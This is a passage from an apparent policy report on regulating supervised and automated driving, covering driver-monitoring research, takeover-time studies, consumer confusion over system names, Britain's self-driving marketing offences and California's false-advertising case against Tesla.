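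This need not excuse the driver, since Koopman objects only to blaming supervisors automatically. A civil court could divide the damages between the driver and the company that designed the system, but dividing responsibility is harder in a criminal court, where the company may not be on trial.

The proposal also needs someone to decide how much monitoring is enough. Courts could apply a standard after each crash, but manufacturers might not know for years whether a camera was good enough. A regulator could instead set a rule, such as the five-second limit in Regulation 171, but manufacturers would then argue that they have met their duty if the car warns the driver at 4.9 seconds. Koopman's two questions would be useful in either system, but they don't specify how much monitoring to require.

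### The loophole at Level 2

Many American state laws on automated vehicles apply only to Level 3 and above. Because manufacturers assign the levels themselves, a company can avoid those laws by declaring that a human supervises its car. Koopman calls this the Level 2 loophole and would close it by extending rules for autonomous vehicles to any Level 2 feature that people could easily confuse with a Level 4 one.

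The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, would go further and include all of Level 2 in federal programmes for automated vehicles. Its director, Brooks (2026), made this case to a congressional subcommittee in January. He was responding to a draft bill that would have adopted SAE's levels in federal law and regulated only Level 3 and above, which he thought would extend the loophole nationwide.

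Brooks argued that Levels 2 and 3 are alike in an important way, since both need a human who can take over the driving within seconds. If anything, this understates his case, because a Level 3 car must tell the person when to take over, while a Level 2 driver may have to notice the problem unaided.

He also pointed out that Level 2 cars have been involved in far more American deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. That is a good reason for a regulator to spend time on Level 2, because a safeguard that prevents the same fraction of crashes in both groups would save more people at Level 2. The totals do not show that Level 2 cars are more dangerous per mile, since there are vastly more of them.

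The underlying complaint predates the bill. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) criticised the American road safety agency, NHTSA, for basing its policy on SAE's levels, because the levels list what the machine does and leave the rest to the human. Engineers call this leftover allocation. A designer automates whatever the technology can manage and assumes that a person can do the remaining tasks, even if they make no sense as a job. At Level 2, these tasks include watching for rare failures, deciding whether the system is suitable for the road, and taking over at once when it isn't.

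Canellas and Haga ask the reader to imagine a two-person team in which only one member has the instructions. The other member knows that their partner may stop working without notice, that they will then have to finish the job immediately, and that any failure will be entirely their own fault. A Level 2 driver has roughly this job, which few people would accept from an employer.

Canellas and Haga connect the design to legal liability through foreseeability. A court may hold a designer liable if, at the time of an accident, scientists already knew of a systematic link between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer had not taken. Canellas and Haga argue that this link was well known, because researchers had been warning since about 1950 that people cannot monitor machines for long periods. If so, a company could not defend itself just by showing that the driver had stopped paying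 attention, because it should have expected that.

SAE would reply that its levels impose no requirements, so following J3016 does not show that a company's design is safe, and a regulator who treats the levels as a safety policy has misused them. The British test avoids part of the criticism because it is not tied to any level, but every feature that fails the test still leaves somebody to do whatever the automation does not do. Canellas and Haga say less about what should replace the levels. They recommend learning from aviation, which, after a series of accidents, abandoned the idea of automating as much as possible. The case is probably stronger for cars, because pilots train with their automation and most drivers do not.

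### Keeping assistance plainly assistance

ETSC shares most of these worries but draws the opposite conclusion. ETSC sees little sense in approving more of these advanced systems, even with extra safeguards, if people supervise them badly. It wants a clear line between assistance and automated driving. When using assistance, it says, drivers should always keep their hands on the wheel, and the car should change lanes only if the driver has explicitly agreed.

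Mütze describes regulation by degree as a series of repairs. Because the driver is responsible, regulators accept software that cannot handle everything on its route, and the driver has to monitor it to make up for this. People monitor badly, so regulators require a camera to monitor the driver. The camera can confirm that the driver is looking at the road, but not that the driver is thinking about it, so the rules need another repair. Mütze would instead ask why a car that does nearly all the driving should have a responsible driver at all.

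Mütze also finds the arrangement unfair. The car steers, brakes and decides when to overtake, but the person remains responsible for all of it and has to supervise, which driving lessons did not cover. One study he discusses suggested that frequent system failures kept Tesla drivers attentive. He points out that no regulator could require a car to fail regularly, so this safeguard disappears as the software improves.

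Regulation by degree partly answers this, because the driver's instruction can stay "you are driving" however many requirements the manufacturer has to meet. ETSC objects that drivers also learn from the car. After a month of feeling it overtake, stop at lights and cross roundabouts, a driver has had hundreds of demonstrations that it can drive and only one instruction to keep watching. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) calls the result a "grey zone".

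A hands-on rule is at least easy for drivers to understand, and the car can check that they follow it. It also keeps them physically closer to taking over. But a driver can hold the wheel and still daydream. Mütze himself blames existing hands-on systems for distraction and overreliance, so the rule would limit these problems without solving them. Requiring consent before each lane change seems more useful because it gives the driver a reason to look in the mirror, although after a few hundred safe lane changes some people will presumably agree without looking.

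In 2024, Mütze could argue that drivers who wanted more automation already had a better option in Level 3 cars, in which the system is responsible for the driving. Mercedes and BMW have since dropped theirs. A strict version of ETSC's line would now leave most European buyers with fairly basic assistance for at least several years. How serious this loss is depends on whether supervised driving prevents crashes or only makes driving more comfortable.

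ETSC replies that there is no public evidence of a safety benefit beyond that of technology the EU already requires, such as automatic emergency braking. That technology is the right baseline, because emergency braking works whether or not the car steers itself. RDW came close to using this baseline when it compared Teslas using the supervised system with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but lacked it. If RDW published that comparison in enough detail for others to check, the other governments would learn much more from it than from the 24 million kilometres without a relevant incident.

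## Can people supervise a machine, or take over from it in time?

Every proposal for cars with somebody in the driver's seat gives that person a job. In supervised driving, they must watch the road while the car drives. Under the British scheme and in the middle category, they must be able to stop reading a book, for example, and take over within seconds. Psychologists have studied both jobs and found that people are poor at watching the road and unpredictable at taking over.

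### The problem of passivity

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a hand move round a blank clock face for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. The task was easy but uneventful, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. The operator of an automated plant has to watch for rare faults, which people do badly, and then take over by hand, using skills that have faded from lack of practice. The plant is also probably behaving unusually at that point, so the operator may need more skill than before automation.

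Cars have the same problem. A driver who is steering and looks away for too long will drift towards the edge of the lane, notice and correct it, so steering keeps bringing their attention back to the road. In a car that steers itself, looking away usually has no consequences, and the driver gradually learns to treat it as safe. People who answered the British consultation called this the "problem of passivity". The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission accepted the research behind it, and concluded that people who have stopped watching the road and thinking about it can do little to respond to an imminent collision.

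Koopman's example of a car that stops at 999 stop signs and misses the next shows why rare failures are hard to supervise, partly because the driver gets so little practice at stepping in. A driver who passes 30 stop signs a day has to brake 15 times a day if the car misses half of them, but only about 11 times a year if it misses one in 1,000, and about once every nine years if it misses one in 100,000.

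The dangerous stage is when the car fails often enough to add a serious risk but too seldom to keep its supervisor alert. Later, failures become so rare that it hardly matters whether anyone is watching. Koopman estimates that an automated drive can go from normal to a fatal crash in roughly five to ten seconds, while a supervisor who has mentally tuned out can need tens of seconds to work out what is happening.

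### Looking without expecting to act

A driver can watch the road and still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments for Volvo Cars with 106 drivers on a test track. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes, and then the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers also gave explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

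With a sample of 76, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The researchers staged the event, so the share is not a crash rate for ordinary roads. But the result is a problem for anyone who relies on driver monitoring, because gaze and hand position are the main things a car can check, and these drivers would probably have passed both checks moments before they crashed.

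Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to what the drivers expected. The drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act. They recommend either building a car that does not rely on the driver at all, or making it unmistakable that the system only assists an active driver. ETSC later argued for much the same choice.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study from 2026, found a similar gap between looking and acting. With the automation on, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision than when they drove manually. Most manual drivers acted in anticipation of the hazard. The study found little reliable evidence that automation delayed drivers' first look at a hazard, which suggests that the delay in acting came mostly after they had seen it.

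Automation can also affect where people look. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) summarises earlier evidence that drivers with their hands off the wheel scatter their gaze more widely, look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at places where a hazard may appear. A camera could help with some of these gaze problems, but it cannot make a driver expect to brake.

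### Supervised driving on real roads

Distraction seems to grow as drivers get used to the technology. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) cites a study in which people who had used assisted driving before were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. In another, drivers became less engaged the longer they used such systems, and were more likely to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually.

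Mütze also relies on a 2006 study of everyday driving, which found that glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least double the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those drivers were steering for themselves. On a clear motorway, a three-second glance may be less dangerous in a car that keeps its own lane and distance, though perhaps not if it coincides with something the software has missed. The finding is still a reason for concern about assisted driving, but the increase in risk may be different there.

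*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence from ordinary roads. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems, covering 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models, mostly in North America. About two-thirds of the clips involve the manufacturer's own system. Excluding turns, lane changes and stops at lights left 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

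Many of these drivers were evidently supervising. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of human braking to the driving after each takeover, then applied it to the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing the gap ahead faster than the model predicted a human would. People do notice at least some of their cars' mistakes, even without an alarm.

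Taking over did not make drivers safe immediately. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, so a 40-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives four seconds. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

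Some of this is unavoidable, since a closing gap will keep closing until the brakes take effect. But it means that a regulator should not treat the danger as over once the human has control. A car that stops assisting when the driver first touches the pedal may do so just when the driver most needs assistance.

The clips include only drivers who took over, so the data leave out anyone who never noticed the problem. Wang and Zhou also did not measure attention. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, software that can either drive a car or record what its factory system does. These volunteers are probably more interested in driver assistance than the average owner, and may supervise it better.

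### How well monitoring holds attention

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of camera monitoring that new European cars must have. They ran two simulator experiments in Munich with 45 people in total. Each person drove a 25-minute urban commuting route five times, with a day or two between drives. The car warned anyone who looked away for five seconds, the limit in Regulation 171, or for a total of ten seconds in any 30, a limit from the safety-rating programme Euro NCAP.

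In the first experiment, the car handled every ordinary situation. In the second, it also reached limits where it had to hand over to the driver, and it gave a message and a sound four seconds beforehand. The researchers then studied failures that came without warning, while the display still showed the system as active. Nkusi and colleagues describe the drivers' behaviour at these failures as "alarming", despite the monitoring.

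The announced limits did help drivers match their trust more closely to what the car could do, keep monitoring it and intervene better. A regulator could therefore require a car to hand back control regularly, with a warning, in places it handles less well. Drivers would get practice without experiencing a real malfunction. Manufacturers may dislike this because it makes the car less convenient. Drivers might also learn to wait for the warning instead of watching the road.

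The experiment may also have made people more careless than usual. The researchers asked participants to imagine driving home after a busy day and to make the trip as comfortable as possible, with a tablet for quizzes and videos within reach. Participants also knew that nobody could get hurt. But many real commuters are tired and have a phone beside them, and the participants had only five sessions in which to become complacent, while an owner makes hundreds of trips a year.

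An NBC News investigation, which Popa describes, found 43 videos of Tesla owners sleeping or not paying attention while the car drove, 17 of which had appeared online in 2026. Drivers in California had also received 13 citations. One owner admitted to sleeping with the system on and said "the taboo has fallen away" as it improved. In September, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transportation secretary what federal regulators intended to do and whether Tesla's monitoring works.

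Forty-three videos are too few to estimate how common this is, and people choose what to film and post. But a monitoring system has to work on unusual drivers too, and this one evidently did not hold every driver's attention. American evidence may not fully apply to the Netherlands, where drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on. Still, explicit instructions did not prevent the crashes in the track experiments, which gives some reason to doubt that instruction alone solves the problem.

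Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". Drowsiness makes people worse at supervising, so a car that needs supervision and detects a drowsy driver should arguably prompt the driver to stop and rest, even though a drowsy driver may well be safer with the system on than without it.

For people who favour regulation by degree, the evidence suggests changing what regulators measure. A rule that requires a warning after five seconds tests whether the camera works, while the obstacle on the track tested whether the driver and the car were safe together. Regulators could require manufacturers to run a similar test with ordinary drivers after a long, uneventful drive. If p is the true share who would crash, the chance that n drivers all avoid the obstacle is

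(1 − p)^n

If 5% of drivers would crash, the chance of seeing no crashes among 59 test drivers is just under 5%. A manufacturer could therefore show with 95% confidence that fewer than one driver in 20 would crash by testing 59 drivers without a crash. It could afford that test, but one in 20 is still a poor result for an obstacle in plain view. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 would crash would take about 3,000 drivers, again without a crash.

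### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Drivers who are allowed to look away from the road have a bigger adjustment to make when the car asks them to drive. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the signal to the first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average of 2.72 seconds. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

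Much of that range reflects how urgent the takeover was. The longest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, and drivers generally took longer when they had more time. They may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Drivers who take over quickly may end up steering violently.

Other factors also changed takeover time enough to matter for the law. Holding a phone or other device added an average of 1.33 seconds, but a hands-free visual task added only 0.29 seconds. Zhang and colleagues recommend against allowing handheld activities where a takeover may be urgent. People responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal, though few studies made this comparison. They were also about a second faster on their second takeover.

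Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues (2020) reviewed 40 papers for Britain's Department for Transport in *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles*. They found that drivers taking over typically look up at the road in under a second, and have a foot on the pedal after about 1.5 seconds and a hand on the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8. Their control is unsteady for the first three to five seconds of manual driving. In one simulator experiment, drivers on their first day strayed up to two metres from the centre of the lane, often crossing the markings. By the fifth day they stayed in the lane but still wandered by 0.5 to 0.8 metres.

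In the same experiment, 49 people chose how to spend their time while the car drove. About 80% used a smartphone at some point in the week. Some moved their seats back to use a laptop, and others swapped their driving glasses for reading glasses, changes they would have to undo before driving. On three occasions during the week, a participant fell asleep. The simulated car lacked the driver monitoring that Regulation 157 requires, so falling asleep should be harder in a real car.

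This rough timetable assumes a car travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres every second. Its rows combine results from different experiments, so an individual driver might not follow it.

| Stage | Seconds after the signal | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First look at the road | Under 1 | Under 36 m |
| Foot on the pedal | About 1.5 | 54 m |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 to 1.8 | 54 to 65 m |
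| First deliberate steering or braking, on average | 2.7 | 98 m |
| Control settles, if this takes 3 to 5 seconds more | 5.7 to 7.7 | 207 to 279 m |
| End of the ten-second period | 10 | 361 m |

The table does not show when the driver understands the road, which involves noticing what is there, working out what it means and predicting what will happen next. Kinnear and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers taking over from automation were slower to look at the side mirror and the speed display than manual drivers who heard a warning at the same point. The drivers taking over had control of the car but knew less about the traffic around it.

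The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) studied this with 97 people in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. Participants spent two to four minutes reading, doing puzzles, eating, drinking or using a phone while the car drove. A beep and a visual alert then signalled them to take over, because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared. They had 30 seconds to respond, and nobody had told them about the ten-second rule.

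On average, they took over in three to five seconds. But they rarely checked their mirrors, and 16.6% of the participants at UCL and 10.4% at Loughborough failed to reach the speed the new conditions required. Some took over without stopping what they were doing, which would still count as a successful takeover if only time were measured. Only 12.1% of those playing Tetris on a handheld phone at UCL fully disengaged from the game, compared with about 90% of those reading a magazine. In some cases, the game kept playing music on the passenger seat, and the driver glanced back at it while driving through the roadworks or traffic.

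At UCL, Tetris players took an average of 19 seconds to slow down for the roadworks, and people who had been doing nothing took 18.9. At Loughborough, the Tetris players took 3.6 seconds and the others 2.6. The large difference between the sites probably comes from the simulators or the way people took control, so the study is weak evidence that phones slow people's reactions to road signs. The missed mirrors and unfinished games are more convincing.

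Training might help. Kinnear and colleagues mention a small pilot study in which people who learned a simple operating procedure checked their mirrors more often, and were more likely to notice a hazard during the handover, than people who received only the manual. Such training is more promising than telling drivers about their responsibilities because it gives them something specific to do. However, someone who borrows or rents the car would miss it.

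### What simulators can establish

Nearly all the takeover evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. A crash in a simulator can't hurt anyone, so participants may respond slowly or trust the car too easily. But they also know they are in a study and expect something to happen, and many take over several times in one session, which makes them faster.

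No single factor can correct for this. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, compares the 2.72-second average with 1,143 real takeovers reported from four manufacturers' vehicles, which averaged 1.14 seconds. But test drivers who were already watching the road may account for many of those takeovers, so we can infer little from them about how quickly a customer reading a newspaper would take over.

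The direction of an effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size. Holding a phone probably slows people's responses on a real motorway, but perhaps not by 1.33 seconds. The experiments also provide very little evidence about long-term use. Kinnear and colleagues found no study of conditionally automated driving that followed people for more than five days, and someone who has read undisturbed on the way to work for a year may respond quite differently to their first alarm.

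Average takeover times also leave out participants who never respond, because they have no time to record, so the published averages look better than they should. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot establish how long a warning would need to be to be safe, because crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver.

### Is ten seconds enough?

Ten seconds was enough for most people in these experiments to take control. An earlier review that Kinnear and colleagues discuss also judged ten seconds adequate, but noted that the driver's state and the situation both matter. A minority of drivers took longer, and the slowest in the Department for Transport's experiment, who had been reading a magazine, took 24.4 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car would have started braking after ten seconds and could have stopped in a motorway lane after 19, before the driver took control.

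One can estimate how many people would be late. The magazine readers at UCL took an average of 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.39. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, which a log-normal curve describes reasonably well. Its two parameters are

σ² = ln(1 + (3.39 / 4.33)²) ≈ 0.48

μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.23

On this curve, roughly 6% of takeovers take longer than the ten-second limit, because the logarithm of ten seconds is about 1.56 standard deviations above μ. The curve's median is 3.4 seconds, close to the 3.5 seconds the researchers measured.

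In the earlier example, a fleet issued 100,000 transition demands a day and people missed 100 of them. If 6% of responses were late, there would be 6,000 late responses a day. That rate is probably too high for real cars, because the participants had no deadline and a car under Regulation 157 must strengthen its signal within four seconds. But even 1% would mean 1,000 cars a day starting to stop in a live lane.

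A longer warning would help some of these people, but the car would have to anticipate problems earlier. At 130 km/h, a 20-second warning means anticipating the problem from 722 metres away. That is easy for a motorway exit on a map, but much harder for fallen cargo or a sudden patch of fog. Liang and colleagues also find that more time improves takeovers only up to a point. If the signal comes very early, people may treat it as a false alarm or let their attention drift again.

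Liang and colleagues propose adjusting the length of the warning to suit the driver. The car would predict how long the driver needs at that moment and add a buffer. Somebody looking out of the window might get eight seconds, and somebody holding a pen and a puzzle book might get 14. This fits the British requirement for a period that is "long enough" better than a single number would. But it depends on predicting the slow responses, which averages describe badly. It also works only when the car detects the problem early enough to give the longer warning.

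The middle category has another weakness. German and French law expect someone who is reading to notice certain events without a signal. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond about 0.6 seconds faster on average to a takeover request than to an event with no request. This difference is modest, but it includes only people who responded. The takeover experiments do not show how many people would miss a siren or a change in the weather altogether while reading. Preferably before a court has to decide which events were obvious, researchers could easily test this by playing a recorded ambulance siren to people reading a magazine.

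The evidence supports the British line better on supervision than on takeover. Since people monitor badly, it makes sense to require that a self-driving car be safe with nobody monitoring it. But the same research is also a reason not to rely on the person to take over when the alarm sounds. A regulator could assume that some people will not take over in time, and test what the car does next as strictly as its ordinary driving. If a driver is still reading after ten seconds, a car that can reach an empty hard shoulder is likely to help more than another five seconds of beeping.

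## Do drivers know which side of the line they are on?

Some people who read at the wheel of a supervised car know the rule and break it. Others believe the car is legally self-driving because of its name or an advertisement. A person whose car has both supervised and self-driving features may think the self-driving one is on when it is off. Clear law cannot correct either mistake by itself. A bright-line rule helps people coordinate only if they have heard of it, and most drivers learn about their cars from salespeople, advertisements and the dashboard rather than statutes.

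### How many categories people can tell apart

*Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, reports a July 2018 online survey of 292 experienced drivers. Each respondent read definitions of six types of automation and, for each type, ticked which of four jobs they would still have to do: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. They scored a point for each job they correctly ticked or left blank, so random guessing would average 2 out of 4.

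Some respondents saw SAE's definitions. The rest saw simpler ones, with these results:

| What the technology does | Names tested | Average score out of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervenes briefly, for example by emergency braking | Safety Assistance, Intervention Technology, Momentary Intervention | 2.74 to 3.05 |
| Shares the driving with the person | Driver Assistance, Assisted Driving | 3.23 to 3.60 |
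| Does all the driving under human supervision | Supervised Driving | 2.60 to 2.65 |
| Does all the driving while a professional supervises a test | Self-Driving Test Vehicle | 2.45 to 2.53 |
| Does all the driving, but only in certain conditions | Intermittent, Conditional or Part-Time Self-Driving | 1.35 to 1.62 |
| Does all the driving for the whole trip | Driverless, Full-Time Self-Driving, Autonomous Driving | 2.43 to 3.06 |

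People did worse than a coin toss on questions about cars that drive themselves only in certain conditions, the first cars that will have to be explained to them under British law. When the right answer was that the person does none of the four jobs, respondents ticked about two and a half on average. This mistake was probably safe, because they would have watched the road unnecessarily. Mistakes about supervised driving are more dangerous, but the scores do not show whether people overestimated or underestimated what they had to do.

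SAE's wording did significantly better for cars that drive themselves in certain conditions, even though engineers wrote it for engineers. This may be because it states that the user isn't expected to respond, while the simpler definition describes only the machine. If so, a public message should probably start with what the person has to do.

Seppelt and colleagues suggested replacing the six levels with two words, "driving" and "riding", because respondents were best at telling the extremes apart. They did not test this. The words suit a supervised car and a robotaxi, but a British user-in-charge is riding for most of the journey and must still respond to a transition demand. If told only that they are "riding", they might reasonably go to sleep and miss it.

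### What names and descriptions suggest

Buyers usually see a product name before they see any definition. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) compared the names of five Level 2 systems in a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers gave each driver two of the names at random and asked which activities would be safe while each system was on. Drivers were most likely to call each activity safe when the system was named "Autopilot". Responses to the other four names differed less from one another.

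Each name got about 800 answers, enough to estimate a percentage to within roughly 3.5 points. The survey cannot easily separate the effect of the word from that of Tesla's reputation, though, and a ban on the word would leave that reputation in place. Some respondents had presumably seen news about Tesla and might have given similar answers about a Tesla system with a duller name.

Descriptions of a system can mislead drivers even without a bold name. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) randomly assigned people to different kinds of training before they drove a Level 2 car on a Maryland highway. According to the US Department of Transportation, one version emphasised the driver's responsibility and the system's limits, and the other its capabilities and how much work it would save. The AAA Foundation for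 Traffic Safety, which published the experiment, concluded that such subtle differences can strongly influence what people expect. It recommends that materials be balanced as well as technically accurate, which is harder for a regulator to check than whether they contain forbidden words.

Tesla has more reassuring figures. In 2016, after Germany's vehicle authority suggested that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, the company commissioned a survey of its German customers. The survey covered 675 owners, according to Fortune (2016). In the results Tesla published, 98% understood that they had to stay in control, and 7% said the name had made them believe the car needed no supervision.

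This is compatible with Teoh's result. Teoh surveyed drivers in general, few of whom had used such a system. Nearly all of Tesla's owners, by contrast, knew about the message telling them to keep their hands on the wheel each time they switched Autopilot on. The name may create a wrong impression that most buyers lose once they use the car. But 7% of 100,000 owners would be 7,000 people, and some owners may not admit to the manufacturer that a name fooled them.

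Regular users can also neglect responsibilities they understand. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that insurers fund, surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports that all three groups were more likely to do other things at the wheel with the system on than when driving unassisted.

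The samples are small, so the true gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points, although the measured gap was 11. Still, the name "Super Cruise" hardly suggests a car that drives itself, so names probably do not explain the pattern. Super Cruise lets people take their hands off the wheel on many highways, and owners may be influenced more by a car that behaves as if it needs no help than by its name. An owner can also be comfortable treating a car as self-driving without believing that the law allows it, and clearer law would do little for an owner who already knows the rule.

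### Two British marketing offences

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended offences to stop companies marketing driver assistance as self-driving. The commissions worried that drivers misled by advertisements would stop watching the road and crash. Parliament put two offences in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which illustrate the difference between a rule and a standard.

The rule in section 78 makes it an offence for a business to use certain terms, listed by ministers, to promote an unauthorised vehicle to people who might use it in Great Britain. The prosecution does not have to show that anybody was confused. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) gives the eight terms the government chose in July: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless"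 and "self-driving". A company may still call a single feature "autonomous emergency braking" if it does not suggest that the whole car is self-driving.

Section 79, the standard, covers any business communication likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The UK government's consultation paper explains that marketing can break this section without using a listed term. "Robotaxi" and "AI driver" fall under it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles*. A court must also assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot drive itself safely and legally, so a company cannot defend its advertisement by proving that the software is excellent.

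From January 2027, both offences should carry an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison. Directors can also be guilty if they consented to the offence or if it resulted from their neglect. Morgan Lewis notes that the same advertisement may also break general consumer law, under which the competition authority can impose a penalty of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover without first going to court.

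Like most rules, the list misses some cases it should cover and may cover some it shouldn't. It omits "Autopilot", which had the strongest effect of any name in Teoh's survey and was ETSC's Frank Mütze's example of a misleading term during the government's consultation. A prosecutor who objected to that name would have to rely on the confusion offence. Read literally, section 78 could also cover a brochure that warns "this car is not self-driving", although a prosecution for that seems very unlikely. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" contains a listed term, and the section has no exemption for adding a qualifying word, so Tesla would probably commit an offence by selling the system under that name in Britain.

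The offences leave a less obvious gap for authorised cars, because both concern the difference between authorised and unauthorised vehicles. Suppose ministers authorise a car to drive itself only in slow motorway traffic, but the maker advertises it as able to drive itself anywhere. Unless ministers limit the listed terms to particular kinds of authorised vehicle, neither offence seems to apply, leaving only general consumer law. ITS UK (2025), a body for the transport technology industry, supported protected terms but warned that they could create further confusion, because companies will introduce automated vehicles in stages and with a range of abilities.

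In a letter to Parliament's transport committee, the minister responsible, Simon Lightwood, argued that companies would undermine authorisation if they could call a car self-driving without first getting it authorised (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses*, 2026). He also reported support from insurers, road safety organisations and major developers of automated vehicles. The developers' support is unsurprising, since they hope to use terms that their competitors cannot.

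The marketing offences apply only to people acting in the course of business. An enthusiast who posts a video of a supervised car driving across a city while its owner eats lunch does not commit one, though the video may influence buyers more than a brochure would.

None of the surveys described here measured what drivers believed both before and after a legal line took effect, so they cannot show how much a line reduces confusion. The UK government's *Safe use rules for automated vehicles (AV)* records that the government tested proposed wording for the Highway Code, but such a test cannot show whether drivers would ever come across the wording. The new offences give researchers a good opportunity to ask drivers in December 2026 in which cars they may stop watching the road, and to ask again a year later. Surveys of about 1,250 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from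 30% to 25% in the share who wrongly named a supervised car. A comparison with a country that had not changed its law would help to separate the effect of the offences from that of everything else drivers heard that year.

### California's case against Tesla

California had no list of forbidden terms to apply to Tesla, so its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to show that the company's marketing was misleading. From May 2021, Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also described a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV brought its case in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard it over five days in July 2025.

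The judge found both names misleading. The Daily Dot quotes the judge as writing that "a reasonable consumer likely would believe" such a car could travel safely without constant attention. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, the judge found that "Autopilot" exploited ambiguity, while "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false".

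The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) records that the department adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or face suspension of its dealer licence. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, so its dealer licence was not suspended.

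Tesla still sued the department that month to overturn the finding. It argued that the DMV had never proved any consumers were confused, and had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. In an earlier statement, quoted in KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing*, the company objected that "not one single customer came forward". The lack of complaints is weak evidence against confusion, because people who wrongly think their car needs no watching have no reason to complain until something goes wrong. Electrek, which is openly hostile to Tesla's claims, reports that the company's own poll in the case found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names.

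Nearly five years passed between the advertisements and the correction. Kaplow's comparison would lead one to expect this kind of delay under a standard, since the department had to prove what ordinary people would take the words to mean. Under section 78 of the British Act, Tesla's argument that confusion was unproved would be irrelevant to the term "self-driving", and a court could decide the case largely by reading the advertisement.

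Customers who form their beliefs about a car from many different sources may also find it hard to sue together over one of those sources. In October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action by customers who alleged that Tesla had deceived them about whether its cars could drive themselves. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that all of the customers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website.

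### One system, several names

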